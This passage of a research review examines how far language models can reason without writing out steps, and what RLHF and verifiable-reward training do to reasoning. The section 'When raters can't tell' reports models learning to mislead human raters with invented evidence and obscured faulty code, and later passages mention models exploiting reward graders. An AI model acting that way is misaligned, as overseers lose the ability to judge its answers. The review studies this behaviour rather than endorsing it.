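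Earlier tests were less strict. In 2022 Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the "compositionality gap", the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both halves separately. In the GPT-3 family, the gap did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models recalled more facts but were no better at combining them. Yang and colleagues later found that for 85% of Press's questions, the starting item and the answer appeared together in a single public training corpus. The models may therefore have recalled some correct answers instead of combining facts, in which case the true gap was wider.

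On the stricter test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o got over 80% of questions right when the bridge was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a certain university is. They got about 6% right when it was a year, as in naming the winner of the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a certain person was born. The country figure comes from at most 166 questions, but the difference is too large to be chance. Both kinds of question need two lookups in sequence, so a shortage of layers alone can't explain the difference. Yang and colleagues suspect that training text combines facts about countries more often.

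Size helps somewhat in newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured the gap again on four tasks. It fell from 72% in the Llama 3 model with 1 billion parameters to 39% in the one with 405 billion. Nearly all of that drop came at the smaller sizes, with no improvement between 70 billion and 405 billion.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also searched the layers of a 3-billion-parameter model for the bridge. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English word, the English opposite appeared in the middle layers before the translation did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. The model seemed to answer these two-hop questions correctly by going straight from the film to the year, although their method could miss a name that the network stores in an unusual form.

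### Facts invented for the test

Filtering can't fully exclude memory, because most developers don't publish their training data. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) made up the facts instead. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on fictional marriages and birthplaces. For example, they trained the models on the facts that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing, then asked where Russ's spouse was born. The training data also included the two-hop answers for several hundred other couples, so the models had seen examples of combining two facts.

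The first finding was that the models did no better than chance when they had to answer at once, although they recalled the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them in writing.

One possible explanation was that the facts were stored in the wrong layers. If a network stores a marriage in layer 20 and the spouse's birthplace in layer 10, it identifies the spouse too late to look up the city. Balesni and colleagues therefore made Llama learn the marriages in its lower layers and the birthplaces in higher ones. In another experiment, they added a training signal that pushed the network to represent the spouse partway through the pass. Neither change helped. Bad ordering was unlikely to be the whole problem, since about half the facts should have landed in the right order by chance.

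The third finding was that the models beat chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. The fourth was that they could combine an invented fact with a real one. After learning that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama 3 8B could sometimes name Scala's creator when asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of facts, it answered about 20% of such questions correctly. It knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it succeeded on roughly a third of the questions it had the knowledge to answer.

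The fourth result shows that the network has enough layers for two separate lookups, so having too few layers is a poor explanation for the first result. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns to produce "Hay" as an answer without learning to use "Hay" as the start of another lookup. They do not explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

Training data may be part of the reason. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 fictional people. The models answered up to 97% of single-fact questions correctly but almost no two-hop questions, and a model six times larger did no better. When the training text also stated combined facts about some of the people, such as the birthday of a person's friend, accuracy on two-hop questions rose as high as 76% for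 those people but stayed near zero for everyone else. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models had learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to combine facts. Their largest model had under a billion parameters, so the result may not hold for models hundreds of times that size.

### How far newer models get

In January 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, reported much better results on questions like the one about Tesla. Each question starts with a fact that is a number, such as someone's age at death. That number then identifies the element with that atomic number, the US state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of an award that many years after 1900. A third step might be to give the state's motto. The links are arbitrary, so the answers are unlikely to be in any training text, and always giving the most common answer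 scores under 5%.

Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions right. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. On four hops, every model was at or near chance. If Gemini 3 Pro's score had fallen by the same proportion from three hops to four as it did from two to three, it would still have been about 19%.

Google doesn't let users switch off Gemini's reasoning. Greenblatt got around this by starting the model's reply for it, and counted any answer that came with reasoning as wrong. Some reasoning could still have gone unreported, and Greenblatt put the chance that this seriously inflated the score at slightly under 10%. The poor results on four-hop questions are evidence against it, since a model using hidden steps should have done well on those too. The scores also depend on the choice of facts. With better-known facts, Opus 4 rose to 52% while Gemini 3 Pro fell to 53%.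 Opus 4 also beat the newer Opus 4.5.

Another of Greenblatt's tests shows how much accuracy drops when a question adds one step that depends on an earlier result. Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Opus 4.5 86% when asked for the sum of two recalled numbers, such as an atomic number and an age at death. A network can look up both numbers in the same layers and then add them. Accuracy fell to 36% and 7% when the models were asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, which requires one more lookup after the addition.

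Opus 4.5 did far better when the prompt contained tables of all the facts it might need. With the question and tables repeated several times, it followed three hops perfectly and four hops more than 75% of the time without writing out any steps. Its layers can therefore support four lookups in a row, so the number of hops alone doesn't set the limit. Depth could still be part of the difficulty, because recalling a fact from the weights may use more layers than finding it in the prompt.

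### Planning steps that models discover and steps they are taught

Multi-hop questions test memory as well as reasoning. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) avoids testing memory by using small networks of points, each with a central point and several branches of equal length. The prompt lists the links and names the point at the end of one branch, and the model must immediately name the first point on that branch. The branches look alike near the centre, so the model has to trace the right one, and the length of the branch sets the number of steps.

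Xu and colleagues trained each model on branches of a single length, with feedback only on whether its final answer was right. A transformer with 1.6 million parameters discovered how to trace three steps, while Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, which are thousands of times larger, reached five. OpenAI doesn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-5.4, so the researchers gave it solved examples in the prompt instead, and it reached seven. These figures are generous because a length counted as solved if accuracy was detectably better than guessing for at least one number of branches.

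Models can carry out longer plans than they can discover in training. After training on shorter branches, the best models could trace up to eight steps, but they never did better than guessing when trained directly on six, seven or eight. In earlier work by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues, small transformers trained on a mixture of short and long problems learned to trace at least 15 steps in one pass. When Xu and colleagues let models write out the steps and showed them how, the models solved 20-step branches, the longest tested, after only 20 training updates.

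The limit of five to seven steps is therefore mostly a limit on learning. It has the same cause as the failure that Ran-Milo and colleagues proved for models that write out their steps, when every training problem is long. Real training data contains both easy and hard problems, so models may discover deeper strategies in practice than they did in these tests. But a developer can't always supply easier versions of a problem, and little ordinary text is arranged to teach a model to reason without writing out its steps.

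### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, placed between the question and the answer. Like any longer prompt, they give the network more positions at which to work in parallel but almost no extra serial depth. If filler improves a model's performance, something other than the number of layers must have been limiting it.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), by Pfau and colleagues, reported that two early models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well with and without filler, and left open whether larger models would learn to use it. Larger models have since learned to do so. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt found that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The multi-hop scores above were also measured with filler. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro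 got 46% on two-hop questions and 18% on three-hop questions.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found the same effect in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, which let them examine what happens at the filler positions. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. The gains were smaller on other tasks, with DeepSeek V3 rising only from 21% to 24% when adding two recalled facts. Filler placed before the question had no effect.

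When DeepSeek V3 added two facts, Brauer and colleagues could read the first fact at the early dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, both facts were usually present but the sum was missing. To check that the model used these values, they copied its stored results for the dots from one question into another. On a simpler task with one recalled fact, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, and that answer became much more likely overall.

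In a chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down. With filler, the values instead appeared in order from lower to higher layers, as in an ordinary single pass, but were spread over more positions. This fits the theory that filler provides more room but not more steps. Filler also nearly doubled Gemini 3 Pro's score on three-hop questions, so part of its trouble with them was a lack of room.

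### Serial and non-serial tasks

The theory predicts that writing out steps will help a great deal on tasks with many dependent steps and very little on tasks that need only a lookup. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, registered a version of this prediction before completing the experiment and tested it on three open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer within a few dozen tokens in one condition and could write up to 2,048 in the other.

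On two sets of mathematics problems, models scored 54 to 68 percentage points higher when they wrote out steps than when they answered at once. On general knowledge and school science questions, writing out steps added between 0 and 4.6 points. Within the mathematics problems, the benefit was larger on those with more equations. Written steps raised Qwen-2.5-32B's accuracy from 46% to 88% on problems involving one equation, and from 15% to 83% on those with seven or more. The benefit stayed about as large when the names and numbers in the school-level mathematics problems were changed, so it didn't come simply from memorized solutions.

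Kurtulush had also predicted that written steps would harm performance on the lookup questions, but they did not. On programming problems, written steps raised the largest model's score by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29. The study has no explanation for this difference. Even the "immediate" answers to these problems could run to 256 tokens, so the result provides little evidence about what a model can do in a single pass.

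The models already got 82% to 95% of the science questions right without written steps, perhaps because they had seen the questions in training, so writing steps could add little. Writing 2,000 tokens also gives a model more computation of every kind, not only more sequential steps, and Kurtulush did not run a version with filler tokens to isolate the effect of the steps. The results match the direction the theory predicts, but they don't show that the architecture prevents better scores without written steps, since a six-step school problem could in principle be solved within 64 layers.

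### Greater size compared with written steps

Larger and newer models do get further in one pass, but in each of these tests, writing out steps helps more.

| Test | Smaller or older model, at once | Larger or newer model, at once | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's two-hop questions | GPT-4: 10% | Gemini 3 Pro: 60% | Claude Opus 4.5: over 95% |
| School mathematics (Kurtulush) | Qwen-2.5-7B: 23% | Qwen-2.5-32B: 40% | 91% for the 7B model, 94% for the 32B |
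| Steps traced along a branch (Xu and colleagues) | Tiny transformer: 3 | GPT-5.4: 7 | At least 20 |

On the school mathematics test, having more than four times as many parameters raised the score by 17 points, while letting the smaller model write before answering raised it by 68. The figures for two-hop questions come from models made by different companies in different years, so they reflect better training as well as size.

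More recent models have narrowed the difference on short problems. According to *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered 84% of a similar set of school problems correctly without writing any steps. A 7-billion-parameter model from 2024 scored slightly higher by writing out its steps, although the two sets of problems differ. Across a range of tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded about half the time on those that take a person three minutes, but the margin of error for that three-minute estimate runs from under one minute to about an hour. GPT-6 Astra does far better than GPT-5.5 at answering multi-hop questions at once, but it reportedly runs some of its layers more than once, so its results can't show what size and training alone would have achieved.

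## What training on human preferences does to reasoning

Newer models are usually both larger and trained differently, so comparing them with older ones can't isolate the effect of training. Isolating it requires testing the same network before and after the training. A few such tests exist for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

### From raters' choices to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 from 2022, set the pattern. As Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Ranking nine answers gives 36 comparisons between pairs. From these comparisons a second network, the reward model, learned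 to give any answer a score r, such that

P(a rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

A difference of 1 between two answers' scores therefore predicts that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 predicts 88%. Human judgement is noisy, and the InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on only about 73% of comparisons.

In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to raise its scores. A reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, so a language model that pursues high scores too hard ends up with answers that score well but that people dislike. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, training tries to maximise

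average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives each possible answer, π_ref is the starting model's probability, and β is the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the answers that the model in training gives. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the model in training favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), RLVR (training with automatically checked answers) has the same objective except for the source of the reward.

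### Reweighting the answers a model already gives

The best possible π has a simple formula. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't help, so r − β(log(π/π_ref) + 1) must be the same for every answer. That makes log(π/π_ref) equal to r/β plus a constant, and so

π(answer) = π_ref(answer) × e^(r/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *EXACT* (2026) gives the full derivation and proves that this optimum is unique.

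Suppose a model that has to multiply 17 by 24 gives one of three answers, and β is 0.5.

| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | e^(r/β) | Probability at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 418 (wrong) | 60% | 0 | 1 | 14.9% |
| 408, without working | 39% | 1 | 7.4 | 71.5% |
| 408, with clear working | 1% | 2 | 54.6 | 13.6% |

The model is now right 85% of the time instead of 40%, although it gives no answer it didn't give before. The answer raters like best is still fairly rare because it started out so rare. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, its share would rise to 99.8%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that as β approaches zero, the model concentrates on the highest-scoring answers among those the starting model could already give.

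The formula rules out only answers that start with a probability of zero, and a language model gives every sequence of tokens at least a tiny probability. The restriction comes from sampling. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the starting model gets each one right one time in ten. It writes the whole proof once in 10^20 attempts. According to the formula, a large enough reward would make the proof the most common answer, but no training run will sample it, so the proof is never rewarded.

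Training can still reach such a proof indirectly. All answers depend on the same weights, so practice on shorter problems might raise the chance of getting each step right from 10% to 90%. The model would then complete the 20-step proof about 12% of the time. Developers can also replace the starting model in the penalty with the newly trained one and continue training. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that, in theory, k rounds of this replacement have the same effect as dividing the penalty's weight β by k.

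The formula also treats each prompt separately and assumes that some setting of the weights produces the ideal probabilities for all of them at once. Where the bounds on a single forward pass apply, no such setting exists, no matter how good the reward is.

### Exam scores before and after

InstructGPT, now of historical interest, was trained to give answers that people prefer. Raters preferred its answers to those of GPT-3 at the same size 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. However, few of the prompts had much to do with reasoning, and about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

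The training lowered scores on several standard tests, including SQuAD, a reading test, and DROP, which combines reading with arithmetic. Mixing some of the original text prediction into the training recovered most of the loss, but InstructGPT still scored below GPT-3 on both. Ouyang and colleagues also noticed that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, such as what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin. They suspected that their instructions had led raters to reward modest answers.

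OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the most direct comparison of exam scores before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice questions from a range of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. Some scores rose and others fell, such as AMC 12, an American mathematics competition, which went from 20% to 32%, and a microeconomics exam, which went from 90% to 77%. Each of these two exams had 25 to 30 questions, so the changes amount to three or four questions and could easily be chance. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4's ability on exams came mainly from text prediction.

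The comparison left out written answers, where RLHF might have made more difference. The prompts also included sample questions with explanations, and the models wrote an explanation before choosing an answer, so the base model got help with writing out its steps, which RLHF might otherwise have taught it to do unprompted. Before the later training, GPT-4's confidence in an answer closely matched its chance of being right, but afterwards the match was much poorer. That could matter for long problems, where a model has to pick out which steps to recheck.

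### When raters can't tell

RLHF can improve reasoning only if raters can tell good reasoning from bad. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when raters often can't. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The researchers ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on general preferences between chatbots and one on judgements of answers to this kind of question.

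| Task and reward | Rise in raters' approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Actual correctness hardly changed in any of the three. On the reading task, where guessing would be wrong half the time, raters ended up close to guessing in one case and worse in the other. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the raters thought to write.

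Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled raters far less often when they were wrong. Since the networks could learn to do better, the problem was the reward rather than the architecture.

The experiment used small models with about 7 billion parameters, and raters with more time would have caught more mistakes. The programming reward came from automatic tests rather than people. Each program had to pass only its two simplest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests themselves. An automatic check that covers too little can therefore have the same weakness as a hurried rater.

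### Marking every step

The best case for human feedback on reasoning comes from asking people to judge single steps. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), a team at OpenAI had people mark each line of a model's solutions to competition-style mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or unclear, stopping at the first mistake. One problem leads to the equation 5x = 2(3x − 7). A rater would mark the next line correct if it were 5x = 6x − 14 and incorrect if it were 5x = 6x − 7. Raters can check a line like this reliably, even if a whole page would be hard to judge quickly. Their marks also show where a solution went wrong, which can't be learned from a wrong final answer alone.

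The team used about 800,000 marks on 75,000 solutions to train a grader. It estimates the probability that each step is right and multiplies these probabilities to score the whole solution. They compared it with a grader trained only on whether final answers were right, and with a majority vote. For each of 500 test problems, each method picked an answer from 1,860 attempts by a model based on GPT-4.

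| Method of choosing | 500 competition-style problems | 234 questions from recent exams, 100 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| Grader trained on marked steps | 78.2% | 72.9% |
| Grader trained on final answers | 72.4% | 63.8% |
| Majority vote | 69.6% | 61.3% |

The grader trained on final answers learned from roughly ten times as many solutions as the grader trained on marked steps, but still did worse. In a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of grader on the same solutions, the one trained on marked steps again did better, although a large grader supplied the marks instead of people.

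These figures measure how well the grader chooses, and it could only choose among solutions the model had already written. Lightman and colleagues chose not to use reinforcement learning on that model, so it became no better at mathematics. The grader sometimes found correct solutions to problems that the model solved only a few per cent of the time, which suggests that its scores would make a useful reward.

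The method also takes a lot of human labor. The team collected nearly 1.1 million marks before discarding some. If each mark took a minute, that is about 18,000 hours of work on 12,000 problems. Raters had to pass a screening test, and they saw the correct final answer while they worked, which would not be available for an unsolved problem.

### What human feedback still does

Researchers soon looked for ways to grade reasoning steps without people. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common method, in which a model continues many times from a given step and software rates the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. Other teams train step graders with formal proof-checking tools, according to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026).

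A learned grader has its own weaknesses, whoever marked its examples. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a finding by Zheng and colleagues that existing step graders typically failed on mathematics harder than the standard problem sets. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model trained directly against such a grader can learn to exploit its flaws without reasoning any better. Wen and colleagues found the same problem with human raters, and here it can arise in the grading of individual steps.

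Preference training has also continued without raters. Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the formula for the optimum so that β × log(π/π_ref) replaces the reward. The language model can then learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. *A Survey on Large Language Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that training on pairs of reasoning paths improved mathematics results, and that a version aimed at the steps of long solutions notably improved results on word problems.

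In mathematics, the preferences often come from a checking program rather than from people. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) describes what it calls the industry standard for repeated rounds of DPO. The model writes 8 or 16 solutions to a problem, a checking program picks the best as the preferred answer, and the software picks one of the failures at random as the rejected answer. Gains from this kind of training are better evidence that checkable rewards improve reasoning than that human feedback does.

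*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes the resulting division of labour, in which RLHF trains for human preferences and RLVR trains for logical correctness. Developers still have reasons to use both. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) cites several studies in which models became less safe after training for reasoning. Human judgement also remains the obvious source of rewards for arguments that no program can check, although raters are least reliable when those arguments are long and technical.

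### How much RLHF can say about architectural limits

RLHF in the strict sense, training on human preferences, has less bearing on whether models can overcome architectural limits on reasoning than its fame suggests. It can make a right answer more common if the model already gives it fairly often and raters recognise it, and it can teach a model to show its working if raters like to see it. A comparison of GPT-4 before and after RLHF found no average gain on exams, though it covered only one model and gave both versions a prompt that encouraged written reasoning.

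RLHF is weakest on long chains of dependent steps, where architectural limits matter most. A rater with ten minutes can't check a thousand moves of a puzzle, so the reward will depend partly on how the solution looks. If a model still fails at such puzzles after RLHF, the cause may be an inaccurate reward, so the failure is weak evidence about what the same network could learn from an accurate one. A reasoning model's success doesn't count as a success for RLHF either, since most of its training in reasoning uses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

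## Before-and-after studies of training with checkable rewards

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the final answer, so a model can't earn a reward for a wrong answer by making it look convincing. Researchers agree that RLVR raises scores on mathematics and programming, but they disagree about whether the trained model can solve problems that its base model could not, or just solves the same problems more reliably. Many base models are public, so outsiders can test the same network before and after training.

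### One round of training

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, uses a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). One round works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. DeepSeek used 16.
2. A program checks each answer and gives it a reward r, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. DeepSeek also gave a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.
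3. The software works out each answer's advantage, A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).
4. Training changes the weights to make answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. A cap limits how much one update can change, and a penalty keeps the model close to a reference version, as in RLHF.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one is right, its advantage is 3.87, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all 16 are wrong, every answer's score equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question in that round.

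Training with checkable rewards doesn't score individual steps, so a pointless remark in a correct answer becomes more likely along with the useful steps around it. The model must train on many groups of sampled answers to distinguish the remark from the useful steps.

### DeepSeek's result

DeepSeek applied this method to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first showing it worked solutions. The training ran for 10,400 rounds, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the model's share of problems solved in one attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking a majority vote over 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Both scores after training are well above the average for human competitors.

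During training, DeepSeek's R1-Zero model began to write much longer answers, in which it checked its work and tried other approaches. Accuracy and length both jumped after round 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens. The number of layers never changed, so the gain came from better weights and longer written reasoning.

DeepSeek avoided learned graders for reasoning tasks because models exploit the graders' flaws during long training. But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed languages. The company therefore built the released model, R1, in several stages that included worked examples and some preference training. It used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds, after finding that using them for more rounds led the model to exploit the reward.

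R1-Zero is strong evidence that RLVR can greatly improve reasoning without changing the architecture. But the base model's one-attempt score of 15.6% doesn't show how many of the problems it could already solve occasionally.

### Counting problems solved in many attempts

To find out, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success is

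1 − (1 − p)^k

A higher one-attempt score after training does not necessarily mean that a model has gained a new ability. A base model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising the one-attempt rate to 80% through training would be a huge practical improvement, but the base model would probably have solved the problem too, given 256 attempts.

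Testers don't know p, so they generate n answers to each problem, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct answer. With 2 correct answers out of 10 and k = 5, the fraction is 56/252, so the estimate is 78%. Treating p as exactly 2/10 would give 67%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. Averaging the estimates over all the problems gives pass@k for the whole test.

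One-attempt scores and large-k scores can move in opposite directions. For example, a base model might solve each of two problems 10% of the time. If training makes it solve one of them every time and the other never, its average one-attempt score rises from 10% to 50%, while its pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) plotted pass@k curves for several open models before and after RLVR. They tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on six sets of mathematics problems, from school to olympiad level. They also tested models on programming and on mathematics questions with images. On the hardest mathematics sets, the models had up to 1,024 attempts at each problem.

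The trained models solved more problems with one attempt each (k = 1), but the base models caught up within tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one mathematics set, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. On AIME 2024, one trained model began nearly 30 points ahead of its base model but finished behind it. The curves for programming and image questions were similar.

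Further training widened the difference. The table shows Qwen2.5-7B's scores on 821 competition-style problems that it had not trained on.

| Rounds of training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss after 150 rounds is only about seven problems. Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms on the same problems, and three of the resulting models scored slightly above the base model at k = 256. The loss of about 43 problems after 450 rounds is harder to dismiss.

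The trained models also solved mostly the same problems as their base models. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained version solved 19, all among those 23. The paper lists individual problems for part of a programming test. The trained model solved 20 of these, and its starting model solved 19 of those 20.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the problems that each model rarely solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems in a set of school word problems, and for five of the six they could judge on AIME 2024. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass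 a set of tests.

Even a solution that looks valid may contain errors. The paper prints two of the base model's solutions to hard AIME problems as examples of correct reasoning. In one, the model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024. It later calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905, and subtracts that from 1,924. The two errors cancel, and the model reaches the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, but either error alone would have made the answer wrong.

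Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what current RLVR can achieve, but their results show that this limit isn't architectural. They tested a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that had been trained to imitate long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a process called distillation. The distilled model solved more problems than the base model at every k, although both have the same architecture. That architecture can therefore hold better weights than RLVR had produced.

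### How rare correct answers get lost

The formula for the best possible result of RLHF also applies to RLVR, and it implies that training should make correct answers more common, even if they start out rare. In *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, Zhou (2026) attributes the losses to the small number of answers in each group. If a model solves a problem once in 100 tries, a group of eight answers contains no correct one 92.3% of the time. With DeepSeek's groups of 16, the figure is still 85%.

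If every answer in a group is wrong, the group provides no signal for changing how the model handles that problem. But training on other problems changes the same weights and makes the model more likely to use its usual approaches, so a rare approach that works can disappear before training rewards it.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B three times and sorted problems by how often the base model solved them. The losses were concentrated among problems that the base model solved in less than 10% of attempts but had a fair chance of solving at least once in 256 attempts. On these problems, pass@256 fell by 39 points.

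Zhou then tried a remedy that starts by sampling eight answers to each problem from the original model. If at least one is right, training proceeds as usual. If none is, training only keeps the model close to its original behaviour on that problem. On the 821 competition-style problems, the one-attempt score was 29.0% with this method and 25.1% with ordinary training. Pass@256 was 73.0% with this method, 68.3% with ordinary training and 69.1% for the base model.

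The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it needs confirmation. The study covers one model family, and its scores for the base model and the first ordinary training run match those of Yue and colleagues to the decimal, so it isn't an independent replication. Its counts of lost problems also conflict, with an average of 654 for the rarely solved problems but only 201 for all problems.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems through training. Some problems that the base model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but a larger number stopped being solvable, so the gains didn't show in the total. This contradicts the claim that RLVR adds nothing, but supports the finding that ordinary training can narrow the range of problems a model solves.

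### Learning to combine skills

A cleaner test uses tasks that a model can't have seen. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) invented functions that change strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g doubles each letter, f turns "cat" into "tac", and g turns that into "ttaacc". They first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the individual functions through ordinary text prediction, then used reinforcement learning on problems that apply two functions in a row.

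The model learned to combine pairs of functions that it had not seen together. Although it had practised only on pairs, its accuracy rose from near zero to about 30% on chains of three functions and about 15% on chains of four. The skill carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew that task's basic operations. Training the model to imitate correct answers to the same problems had none of these effects.

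In a post about the work, Yuan and colleagues report that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model excellent at those functions but unable to combine them. They also argue that base models catch up with trained models at large k only on tasks the base models already do fairly well. If a base model solves most problems within 256 attempts, pass@256 leaves little room to detect a new ability.

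*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar failure in mathematics. After reinforcement learning on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each, but in almost all cases they could not solve problems that required both. The training deliberately left out such problems, so this result agrees with what Yuan and colleagues found when they trained on single functions. On problems that called for a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that practice on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while practice on separate skills did less for combining them.

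*Select and Improve* (2026) found a stricter condition for reinforcement learning to help. Its problems chain several calculations in a finite field, a number system with a limited set of values. Reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts worked well if the model had already learned from worked examples with two parts. Without such examples, reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model could do each part separately.

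The paper says this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. One possible explanation is that Yuan's group trained on pairs, which a model might sometimes get right by chance, whereas *Select and Improve* started reinforcement learning on longer chains, where early successes would be much rarer. This would also fit the learnability theorems described earlier, in which training succeeds only if the right steps already lead to some rewards.

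*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* gives further evidence that training with checkable rewards can produce new abilities. Researchers trained a small transformer from scratch on simple rules for rewriting symbols, so they knew everything in its training data. They then rewarded it only for correct final answers. It solved new problems that the earlier version rarely solved even when given many more attempts. Repeatedly training it on its own correct answers helped only at first.

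### Longer training and graded problems

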